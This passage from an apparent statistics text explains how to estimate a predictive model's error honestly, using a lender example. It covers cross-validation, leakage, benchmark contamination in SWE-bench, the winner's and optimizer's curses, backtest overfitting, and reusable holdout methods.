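For forecasts, Keevers describes a rolling split. The analyst fits the model to everything before a certain date, predicts the next time step, moves the date forward and repeats. Three-year loans also require a gap between the fitting data and the test data. If the test loans date from January 2023, the model has to be fitted to loans made by January 2020, because those were the only ones whose full outcomes the lender knew by then. Fitting it to loans from 2022 would use outcomes that nobody had yet. With the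 older data, the error rate may well be higher than 8%. That higher rate is a better guide to how the model will do on next year's applicants, who will also arrive several years after the loans used for fitting.

Keevers points out that the test can't detect the wrong kind of split. The lender has to know that its loans are grouped by branch and year. It can at least try several splits. An error of 8% with a random split and 11% with a time-ordered one would show that time matters.

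No formula settles how much data to hold back. Testing on 5,000 loans instead of 2,000 would narrow the range to about ±0.8 points, but would leave 5,000 loans for fitting instead of 8,000. Many analysts refit on all the data after the test, which usually improves the model a little. Strictly speaking, the 8% then describes the earlier model, not the one in use. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that refitting can make the error range slightly too narrow for the new model, though they don't consider this a practical concern.

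### Cross-validation

Someone with 90 cases can hardly afford to set 20 aside. Cross-validation lets every case serve for both fitting and testing, though never for the same model at once. The common version is called k-fold. With ten folds, the lender would proceed as follows:

1. Shuffle the 10,000 loans and deal them into ten folds of 1,000.
2. Fit a model to nine of the folds and record its losses on the tenth.
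3. Repeat until each fold has been the test fold once.
4. Average the 10,000 recorded losses.

Each loss comes from a model fitted without that loan. The procedure produces ten models, but the lender normally discards them, fits an eleventh to all 10,000 loans, and reports the average loss as the eleventh model's error.

If the lender also wants to choose a setting, such as the strength of a penalty on the weights, it needs a second layer of cross-validation. Keevers notes that a single test set can't be used both to select a model and to give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, because information would pass from the test set to the model. In nested cross-validation, the lender sets one outer fold aside and runs cross-validation on the other nine to pick the penalty. It then refits on those nine with the chosen penalty and scores the resulting model on the outer fold. It chooses the penalty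 afresh for each outer fold, so the final average covers the whole procedure, including the selection. With three candidate penalties and ten folds in each layer, this takes 310 fits.

Bates and colleagues proved that for least-squares regression with normally distributed noise and fixed features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error. In that setting, the true error depends only on the fitted weights, and the estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between outcomes and fitted values. The weights and residuals are independent by a classical result. Cross-validation on a second set of outcomes from the same borrowers would therefore be just as informative about the first model as cross-validation on the data used to fit it.

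Cross-validation therefore estimates the average error of the models that the same algorithm would produce from many data sets of this size. It doesn't show whether this particular data set produced a lucky or an unlucky model. Bates and colleagues found that the estimate was only weakly related to the particular model's error in simulations of logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and of regressions with a penalty. The distinction matters when there are many features and few cases, but it hardly matters for a model with 20 weights fitted to thousands of loans, because every data set of that size would produce much the same model.

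A single split does rate the particular model, but with fewer test cases. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, combine the two. One version is a weighted average:

$$\frac{\hat E_0/\sigma^2+\hat\mu/\tau^2}{1/\sigma^2+1/\tau^2}$$

Here $\hat E_0$ is the error of the chosen model on its own held-back cases, $\sigma$ is the standard error of that figure, $\hat\mu$ is the average error over many random splits, and $\tau$ measures how much the true error varies between models from different splits. Suppose the lender's single test gives 8.0% with a standard error of 0.6, the average over splits is 8.6%, and $\tau$ is 0.3. The combined estimate is 8.5%. Since the models differ little, most of the gap between 8.0% and 8.6% is probably due to chance in the single test.

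In simulations by Pan and colleagues, the combination was never noticeably worse than the better of the two estimates it combined, but the improvement can be small. When they predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 80 training cases and 220 held-back ones, the single-split estimate differed from the model's true error by 11.6% on average, and the best combination differed by 10.9%.

### Error bars that are too narrow

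The 10,000 losses from cross-validation are not independent, so the usual formula, which assumes they are, can give ranges that are too narrow. Bates and colleagues applied the formula to simulated data with 90 cases and 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. Ranges that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it 10% of the time.

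The losses are not independent, because each case helps to fit the models that the analyst tests on the other cases. With $n$ cases in $K$ folds, the variance of the average loss is

$$\frac{a_1}{n}+\frac{n/K-1}{n}\,a_2+\frac{n-n/K}{n}\,a_3$$

where $a_1$ is the variance of a single loss, $a_2$ is the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and $a_3$ is the covariance of two losses in different folds. The usual formula keeps only the first term. With 90 cases in ten folds that term is $0.011a_1$. If losses in different folds have a correlation of just 0.01, the third term adds $0.009a_1$ and nearly doubles the variance. A correlation that small is easy to overlook, but it applies to thousands of pairs.

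Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula applied to the losses recorded in a single run can estimate the variance without bias for every possible population. Estimating the three quantities from those losses therefore can't remove the bias in every case. The proof doesn't rule out estimates that rely on assumptions or on more runs.

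Bates and colleagues took the second route, using a different procedure that they also call nested cross-validation to measure how far off cross-validation tends to be. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the resulting estimate with the error on the fold they set aside. The squared difference includes both the inaccuracy of cross-validation and the random error of the small fold. They estimate the random error from the spread of losses within the fold, subtract it, and average the result over many folds and shuffles. In their fuller experiments on the 90-case example, the ranges missed the true error 13% of the time instead of 28%, but were about 1.5 times as wide. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Their experiments used 200 shuffles with ten folds, which requires about 20,000 fits if the analyst runs every step separately.

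The problem shrinks as the data grow. With least-squares regression on 20 features, Bates and colleagues found that the ordinary ranges were poor with fewer than about 400 cases. Our lender has 10,000 loans, so the ordinary formula would probably work well enough if the model is simple and the loans are independent.

### Judging a model and judging a learning algorithm

The lender might say "our model is wrong 8% of the time" or "our method is wrong 8% of the time". Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, show that these claims need very different amounts of evidence. The error of a model $\hat f$ is the familiar $R(\hat f)$. The error of an algorithm $\mathcal A$ with training sets of size $n$ is the average of $R(\hat f)$ over all the training sets it might have received:

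$$R_n(\mathcal A)=\mathbb E\big[R(\hat f_n)\big]$$

The 2,000 held-back loans are enough to judge the model. But to judge the algorithm that produced it, the lender has to know how much the results would vary with other training sets, and it has only one training set, of 8,000 loans.

Luo and Barber consider any "black-box" test, meaning one that may run the algorithm as often as it likes, on real or invented data, but may not examine how the algorithm works. The test should certify that the algorithm's average error is below a threshold $\tau$, and for every possible algorithm and population it should have at most a probability $\alpha$ of certifying wrongly. If there are infinitely many possible cases and the losses are bounded, then, apart from a tiny correction to $\tau$, its chance of certifying a good algorithm is at most

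$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tau-R_n(\mathcal A)}{R_{\max}-\tau}\right)^{N/n}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases available and $R_{\max}$ is the error of the worst possible rule. The exponent is the important part, since it counts roughly how many separate training sets the data could supply.

Suppose the lender wants to certify an average error below 10% with $\alpha=5\%$, and the algorithm's true average error is 8%. Reversing every prediction of a rule with 8% error produces a rule with 92% error, so $R_{\max}$ is at least 0.92. With $N=10{,}000$ and $n=8{,}000$, the chance of certifying the algorithm is at most 5.2%, compared with the 5% the lender could get by ignoring its data and certifying at random one time in twenty. Even a perfect algorithm would have at most a 5.7% chance of being certified. An 80% chance of certifying the algorithm with 8% error would require more than 900,000 loans.

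The limit is so strict because the guarantee has to cover even contrived algorithms. An algorithm could work well on every data set the tester tries and fail whenever the training data contain one of a large number of unusual records that are missing from the lender's files. Running it more often on the same 10,000 loans wouldn't expose this. Luo and Barber show that when the worst possible rule is nearly always wrong, a simple test almost reaches the limit, so resampling can't improve on it much. The test divides the data into separate batches, fits a model to each and tests each model on a single new case.

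An algorithm is stable if removing one training case changes its losses only slightly. Luo and Barber prove that the same limit applies to stable algorithms unless the stability is extreme. In that case, every training set gives a model with practically the same error, so measuring one model's error is enough to evaluate the algorithm. They also prove a similar limit for determining which of two algorithms is better.

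Cross-validation is still useful despite this result, which concerns guarantees made without assumptions. Someone who uses ordinary regression knows a good deal about how it behaves and can draw on theory. But for a complicated algorithm, the reliability of a cross-validated score depends partly on the algorithm not behaving strangely.

Someone about to act on a prediction needs to know how accurate the fitted model is. The next loan applicant will be judged by one fixed rule, and how well the same algorithm would have done with other data doesn't affect her. Researchers who recommend a method to others need to know how accurate the algorithm's models tend to be across datasets. A lender that refits its model automatically every month also comes to need this, because a test of January's model is only indirect evidence about June's. If the lender tests each new model on held-back loans before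 using it, it only has to estimate the accuracy of that model, which is easier.

### Leakage

This section has so far assumed that the held-back cases were separate from the fitting. Leakage occurs when the model is fitted or tested with information that will not be available when someone uses it. The score then usually overstates the model's accuracy, and a larger test set makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

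Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight kinds. The lender could fall into any of them:

| Kind of leakage | How it could happen to the lender | A check |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test data | It reports the error on the 8,000 fitted loans | List which loans went into fitting |
| Preprocessing before the split | It copies defaulted loans to balance the data, then splits | Split first, and prepare each part using only the 8,000 |
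| Choosing features before the split | It keeps the 20 features that best track default in all 10,000 loans | Shuffle the outcomes and rerun everything |
| Duplicates | Two merged databases list some loans twice | Search for identical and nearly identical files |
| Illegitimate features | It includes the number of payment reminders sent | Record when each feature became known |
| Future data in the training set | It fits to loans from 2024 and tests on loans from 2022 | Split by date |
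| Related cases on both sides | One borrower has a loan in each part | Split by borrower |
| Unrepresentative test cases | It drops awkward cases that are neither repaid nor clearly in default | Compare the test cases with the stated population |

If 200 of the 2,000 test loans were copies of training loans and the model got every copy right, all 160 errors would come from the other 1,800 loans, and the error on new cases would be 8.9% instead of the 8% measured in the test. Reminders distort the test more because they go out after a borrower has missed a payment. A model that uses them might look almost perfect in the test, but there would be no reminders to base a prediction on when someone applies. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a published model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

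Choosing features before the split is a less obvious mistake. Imagine 100 cases, half of them defaults, and 1,000 yes-or-no features set by coin tosses. The best feature will match the outcome in about 66 of the 100 cases by chance. If the analyst picks it using all 100 cases and then holds back 20 at random, it will match about 66% of those 20 on average, but only 50% of new cases. The held-back accuracy is too high because the 20 cases helped to select the feature.

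Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that reported such errors in machine-learning research and found 22, covering 294 affected studies in 17 fields. By May 2024, a later list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers covering 648 affected studies in 30 fields. These counts don't show what share of all studies suffer from leakage, because researchers tend to publish a review when they find problems. Rates also differ widely between reviews. One in law found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

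Their case study shows why the code matters. They reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil war. Four of these reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using training and test data together. In two others, they had incorrectly reused a data set with filled-in values, and in the fourth, they had used features that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. Papers in leading journals can have leakage too. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that had collected over 600 citations before anyone noticed the leakage.

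The most common sign of leakage is a score that is too good for the problem. If experienced loan officers are wrong about 9% of the time and a new model is wrong 1% of the time, leakage is more likely than a real improvement of that size. Another sign is that nearly all the accuracy disappears when the analyst removes one feature, or splits the data by date or borrower instead of at random. These signs can also appear without leakage, because one feature may really be that informative, or the world may have changed between the dates. The analyst still has to find the cause.

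Shuffling the outcomes, used earlier to check whether a low training error meant anything, can also expose leakage. This time the lender shuffles all 10,000 outcomes before preparing the data, then runs every step, including the test. If the model beats the baseline by more than chance would explain, the outcomes of the test loans are getting into the fitting. This check catches the mistake with the 1,000 coin-toss features but not the leak from payment reminders, because shuffling also breaks the connection between reminders and default. To find that kind of leak, the lender needs someone who knows when each entry in the file was made.

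### Test questions in the training data

Leakage is particularly hard to rule out for language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. A public test can end up in that text along with its answers, a problem called contamination. People using another company's model usually can't search its training data for copies of the test.

SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. It consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects, each based on a fault that human programmers had already fixed. A model receives the description of the fault and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after experienced programmers had screened the problems, and AI companies soon reported scores on it with each new model.

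In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required an option with a particular name that the problem description didn't clearly call for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the option and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the improvement in the best published result over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 the model solved from memory.

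OpenAI then tested for contamination systematically. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. Another model judged how much specific information the replies contained and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or details of the task word for word. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This proves that the training data included some of the problems. It doesn't show how much the scores were inflated, although OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data.

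Faulty checks, by contrast, lowered scores. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the checks rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that wasn't in the problem description. The 138 were the hard cases, so this isn't the rate for the whole test, but it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If none of those could be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it couldn't score above about 84%. A model might exceed that by remembering the answers, and we couldn't tell from the score alone whether it had done so or was better at programming.

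The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the test "Flawed". It also describes how answers can leak during the test, because the projects' files can contain their later history, including the human fix. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes everything after the date of the original report and blocks internet access.

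Replacing the test didn't solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. The best score on that test's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and retracted the recommendation. Some checks were too strict, and others let incomplete solutions pass.

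Even a clean score would show only how often a model's solutions pass the checks. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such tests to psychological ones, where inferring a broader ability from a score requires further assumptions. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examined one of those assumptions in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It paid people who maintain three of the 12 projects to review solutions by five models alongside the original human ones. These maintainers would have rejected many solutions that had passed. A company deciding whether to let a model change its software needs to know how often its own engineers would accept the result.

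Asking a model to recite the test can prove that the test was in its training data but can't rule it out, since a model may have learned from a problem without being able to repeat it. Problems written after the model's training data were collected are safer, as are private problems that have never been online. The company could take a few hundred faults that its engineers recently fixed in unpublished code, remove the fixes and all later history, and have the engineers judge the model's attempts. With 500 such problems and a success rate around 80%, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±3.5 percentage points.

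## Choosing among many models without being misled by the best score

The lender's 8% is an unbiased estimate if the lender fitted one model and tested it once. More likely, it tried several learning algorithms, sets of features and penalties, and kept the model that made the fewest errors on the 2,000 held-back loans. The winning score is then too good on average, even if every test was done correctly.

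### The best of fifty models

Suppose the lender tests fifty models that all have a true error of 8%. Each measured error rate varies around 8% with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If the fifty test errors were independent, the lowest measured error rate would on average be about 2.25 standard errors below the true rate, or near 6.6%. The model with that rate would do no better on new borrowers than the other 49, even though it looked better in the test.

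We can also use the same arithmetic to estimate the true error from the best score. If the lender's 8% was the lowest error among fifty equally good models, their true error would be about 9.5%, hardly better than the 10% from predicting that nobody defaults.

One can widen the range around each score so that it covers all the models at once. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that one model's score is off by more than $t$. The chance that at least one of $k$ scores is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this total to 5% gives

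$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of held-back loans.

| Models tested | Expected best score if all have 8% true error | Range that covers every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | ±3.0 points |
| 10 | 7.1% | ±3.9 |
| 50 | 6.6% | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | ±5.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | ±5.7 |

The range grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $k$, and it holds even for models with correlated errors. But the expected best scores assume independence, so they exaggerate the problem for candidates that make mostly the same mistakes. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.9, the expected best of fifty would be about 7.6%.

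The usual remedy is to choose a model on one set of cases and measure its error on another. The lender could use 1,000 of its held-back loans as a validation set to pick a model, and the other 1,000 as a test set to estimate its error. This removes the bias, but the 95% range widens from ±1.2 to ±1.7 points, and the choice becomes less reliable because it rests on fewer loans.

Repeating the split many times makes better use of the data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for language models, where the candidates are often different wordings of the instructions. The method starts from a fixed shortlist and a new pool of test questions. In each split, one part of the pool determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the other part measures the weighted result. The weights are smooth functions of the scores, so the method can calculate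 error ranges that allow for the selection. But with the setting used in the main experiments, candidates that score 80% and 70% get weights of about 52% and 48%. The estimate then describes something close to a random pick from the shortlist, while a company that deploys the top scorer needs to know how well that candidate will perform.

A model can be a good choice even if its score overstates its accuracy. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the bias in the winner's score from the loss caused by choosing the wrong winner. The paper deals with experiments that compare several treatments, but the distinction applies to models too. Suppose the best model available is right 92.5% of the time, but the lender picks one that is right 92.0% of the time because it scored 93.5% in the test. That score overstates the chosen model's accuracy by 1.5 points and the best model's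 accuracy by 1.0. The lender loses the difference, 0.5 points of accuracy, by choosing the wrong model, and decision theorists call this loss regret.

In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no correction was best for every purpose. Picking the treatment with the highest average worked well for minimizing regret, because it uses all the data to make the choice. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and measuring it on the rest gave a better prediction of how it would perform, unless the treatments differed greatly. Corrections tend to make an estimate more variable, so a company that needs confidence that a new treatment beats its current one may be worse off with a corrected figure.

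### The optimizer's curse

People face the same problem when they use predictions to choose what to do. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. If someone predicts the value of several options and takes the one with the highest prediction, its value will on average be lower than predicted, even when each prediction is unbiased.

The proof takes one line. Let $V_i$ be the prediction for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Call the option with the highest prediction $w$ and the option with the highest true value $b$. Then

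$$\mathbb E[V_w]\ \ge\ \mathbb E[V_b]\ =\ \mu_b\ \ge\ \mathbb E[\mu_w]$$

The first inequality holds because $w$ has the highest prediction, the equality because the predictions are unbiased, and the last inequality because no option is better than $b$. The expected disappointment is the difference between the first and last terms.

Smith and Winkler calculated it for three options whose predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Most of the figures in their original paper were too low because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gave new ones:

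| Distance between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment | Figure first printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At a distance of 1, the decision maker picks the best option almost three-quarters of the time, but the expected disappointment is still more than half a standard deviation.

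Their remedy is to pull each prediction toward a typical value, by more if the prediction is noisy. This is called shrinkage. If the true values of such options have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, the prediction error has variance $\sigma^2$, and both are normally distributed, the adjusted prediction is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i-m)$$

This is the average true value of the options that would receive the prediction $V_i$. If the decision maker ranks options by the adjusted figures, the top option's true value equals its adjusted figure on average, so the expected disappointment is zero.

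Suppose our lender wants to open a branch in one of two towns. Its earlier branches made $50,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $30,000. It predicts $120,000 for an unfamiliar town, with a prediction error of $60,000, and $100,000 for a familiar one, with an error of $10,000. Shrinkage multiplies the prediction's distance from $50,000 by 0.2 for the unfamiliar town and 0.9 for the familiar one. The adjusted predictions are $64,000 and $95,000, so the lender should choose the familiar town.

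When all the predictions are equally precise, shrinkage changes the expectations but not their order. Say the lender's fifty models have an average error of 8.0% on the held-back loans, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance leaves about a quarter of it for real differences between the models. Shrinkage therefore keeps about a quarter of each score's distance from the average, so a best score of 6.4% becomes 7.6%.

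The correction is only as good as the assumed $m$ and $\tau^2$. Analysts usually estimate them from the options themselves, using a hierarchical Bayesian model. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls co-writing a paper that used the same kind of analysis, a year after Smith and Winkler's. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report from tests at Meta that their version reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

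Shrinkage and separate test data both deal with random errors, but neither helps much if the evaluation repeats a systematic error. This can easily happen when the decision changes what people can observe. For example, refugees might have a 40% chance of finding work in either of two cities, while a model wrongly predicts 50% for older people in the northern city, where the records contain few of them, and 40% for everyone else. A program that maximizes predicted employment sends the older half north, which gives a predicted employment rate of 45% when the true rate is still 40%. If the mistake comes from the form of the model, a second model of the same form, fitted to other refugees, will also predict 45%.

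Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked at 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under other decisions. The researchers simulated a refugee program in which no assignment could do better than a random one, and the standard method still reported gains of around 60%. Neither splitting the data nor having an accurate and stable model prevented this. The simulation doesn't prove that gains reported for real programs are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one team working on refugee placement established gains without relying on such a model.

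If past decisions were random, an analyst can use their outcomes to test a new assignment rule. If a coin toss had decided which of two cities each refugee went to, the new rule would agree with the toss for about half of them, and the analyst could judge the rule by those refugees' observed outcomes. With unequal probabilities, the analyst weights each matching case by one divided by the probability of the assignment that the person received. Matches become rare when there are many options. With 20 equally likely cities, only about one refugee in 20 would match, and the uncertainty range would be about 4.5 times as wide as if everyone's outcome under the new rule had been observed.

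### Trading rules chosen on past prices

Investors can backtest a trading rule, which means simulating it on years of old prices, in a fraction of a second. A popular kind of rule is to own a share whenever its average price over the last $m$ days is above its average over the last $n$ days. With periods of up to 200 days, there are 19,900 such rules for each share, and the best will look profitable even if prices follow no pattern.

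The standard score is the Sharpe ratio, which divides a rule's average return above that of a risk-free investment by the standard deviation of those returns. For a worthless rule, the annual ratio measured over $y$ years varies around zero with a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt y$. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, estimate the best ratio that $N$ independent, worthless rules will produce:

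$$S_0\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt y}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, $\gamma$ is about 0.577, and $e$ is about 2.718. After 10 tries on one year of data, the expected best score is 1.57.

The formula can also be solved for the length of backtest needed to keep the expected best ratio among worthless rules at a chosen level. With five years of prices, 45 independent rules are enough to produce an expected best ratio of 1. Keeping it at 1 with a thousand rules would take more than ten years of prices. Most rules people try are similar to each other, so the effective number of independent rules is smaller than the number of backtests, though usually nobody knows by how much.

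The deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrects for the number of tries and for returns that aren't normally distributed:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\hat S+\tfrac{g_4-1}{4}\hat S^2}}\right)$$

$\hat S$ is the measured ratio and $S_0$ is the best ratio expected from worthless rules. Both are per period, not per year, and $T$ is the number of periods. The skewness $g_3$ is negative when extreme losses are more common than extreme gains. The kurtosis $g_4$ is 3 for normally distributed returns and higher when extreme returns are more frequent. The result is the probability that a rule whose true ratio was only $S_0$ would have scored lower than this one.

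Suppose a rule has an annual ratio of 1.2 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns. If the analyst tried no other rule, $S_0$ is zero and the formula gives 99.6%. If the rule is the best of 45, $S_0$ is 1 a year and the formula gives 67%. The backtest is the same in both cases, so an investor can't tell which figure applies without knowing how many rules the analyst tried. Bailey and colleagues complain that financial analysts rarely disclose this number.

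Holding back some of the prices doesn't solve the problem if the analyst can keep testing rules on them. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will on average pass one worthless rule in every 20. Analysts also know roughly what happened in the years they hold back. David Leinweber and a colleague, Sisk, avoided both difficulties by presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results six months later, using prices that did not exist yet.

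According to Bailey and colleagues, an overfitted rule has a negative expected return when prices have memory. For example, if prices tend to drift back toward an earlier level, a rule selected because it profited from an accidental rise will tend to lose money when the rise reverses.

### When earlier scores shape later models

The list of candidates usually changes during testing, although the discussion so far has treated it as fixed beforehand. An analyst sees a score, changes the model and tests again on the same cases, which is called adaptive reuse. Each score contains a little information about those particular cases, and this information can build up in the model as the analyst revises it.

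As an extreme example, suppose an analyst has 2,000 held-back test cases with yes-or-no answers, half of them yes, and 1,000 rules that answer by tossing a coin. The best rule will score about 53.6%. She then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The rules are now right on about 50.9% of the test cases on average. Combining these small advantages makes the majority vote right on about 71% of the test cases, but it is still right on only half of new cases.

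With $k$ rules and $n$ cases, the best rule on a fixed list beats 50% by about $\sqrt{\ln k/(2n)}$, while the vote beats it by about $\sqrt{k/n}/\pi$. The vote therefore produces an error of the same size with far fewer tries.

The bound for a fixed list covers the 1,000 original rules but not the combined rule the analyst built from their scores. She could have built any of $2^{1000}$ combinations, depending on which rules she reversed. A bound that covered all of them would be ±42 points, which is too wide to be useful.

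Developers who keep each change that improves the score are doing a mild version of what someone submitting coin tosses does, even if they don't intend to cheat and never see the test cases.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the reusable holdout, a way to answer many questions about the same held-back data. For the lender it would work like this:

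1. The analyst submits a model, and a program calculates its error on the 8,000 fitted loans and on the 2,000 held-back ones.
2. If the two errors differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, the program reports only the training error.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-back error plus some noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. It stops answering when the budget is used up.

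If a model's error is 7.5% on the training data and 8% on the held-back loans, the analyst might receive the reply "7.5%". The analyst then learns almost nothing about the held-back loans except that the training error was about right. If the errors were 3% and 9%, the reply would be near 9% and would use up one unit of the budget.

Because of the noise, replacing any one loan hardly changes the probabilities of the replies, a property called differential privacy. A model built from those replies therefore can't fit any single loan closely. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, all the replies are close to the true errors, however the analyst uses them. Apart from slowly growing factors, the amount of held-back data must grow with the logarithm of the number of questions and with the square root of the budget. An analyst can therefore ask very many questions as long as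 few of the models overfit. But the proof needs far more than 2,000 loans to give a useful guarantee.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder, also published in 2015, for competitions in which a public leaderboard shows each team's score. The Ladder stores the best error so far. If a new model beats that error by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. A run of 1,000 coin-toss rules would set only about seven or eight new records even without a margin, so the voting attack would have very little information to use.

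The Ladder guarantees that the published figure stays close to the lowest true error among the models submitted so far. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, the gap is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. The Ladder needs much less data than a system that must answer every question accurately, because its guarantee doesn't cover submissions that didn't set a record.

A simpler version has a guarantee that the lender can calculate. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reply to each submission with a single bit, which is 1 if the model beats the best so far and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the lender allows 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement. By the time of the $j$-th improvement, the number of possible sequences of replies is at most the number of ways to place the other $j-1$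 among the submissions:

$$N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$$

Given the training data, each sequence of replies leads to one particular model, so the analyst could have reached at most $N_j$ models, and the bound for a fixed list applies to all of them. With 2,000 loans and 95% confidence for all seven together, the range is ±3.8 points for the first model and ±7.4 points for the seventh improvement, when $N_j$ is about 14 million. The range would be ±4.4 points for a list of fifty models fixed in advance, because the replies would not have guided the search.

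### How much overfitting happens in practice

When this theory appeared, researchers had been reusing the same public tests for years, so many published scores might have been badly inflated. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this by collecting new test images for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 3–15% lower for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% lower for ImageNet.

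These large drops seem more likely to come mainly from some remaining differences between the old and new images, despite the researchers' efforts, than from adaptive reuse. If adaptive reuse were the main cause, later models should have lost their lead on the new images, because their developers had had more scores to learn from. Instead, the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 after studying over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors can see their scores on one set of cases during the contest, while a separate set decides the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the visible scores.

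In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (October 2026) measured what happens when people break the rule against tuning on test data. Hyperparameters are settings that the analyst fixes before fitting, such as the strength of a penalty. The researchers used two image benchmarks, including CIFAR-10, and three language benchmarks, with eight kinds of model for each. In every run they split the data afresh, fitted a model with each of 30 random settings, and chose the best setting twice, once by validation score and once by test score. They did 30 runs for each kind of model on each benchmark, fitting 36,000 models in total.

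| Test | Gain from tuning on the test set | Normal variation between runs (standard deviation) | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.08–0.18 points | 0.21–0.29 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41% |
| MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 13% |

Tuning on the test set raised scores for all 40 combinations of model and test, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. In many runs, the same setting was best on both the validation and test sets, so tuning on the test set gained nothing. When Fregonara and colleagues tried the chosen CIFAR-10 models on separately collected images, the ones tuned on the test set no longer had an advantage distinguishable from noise.

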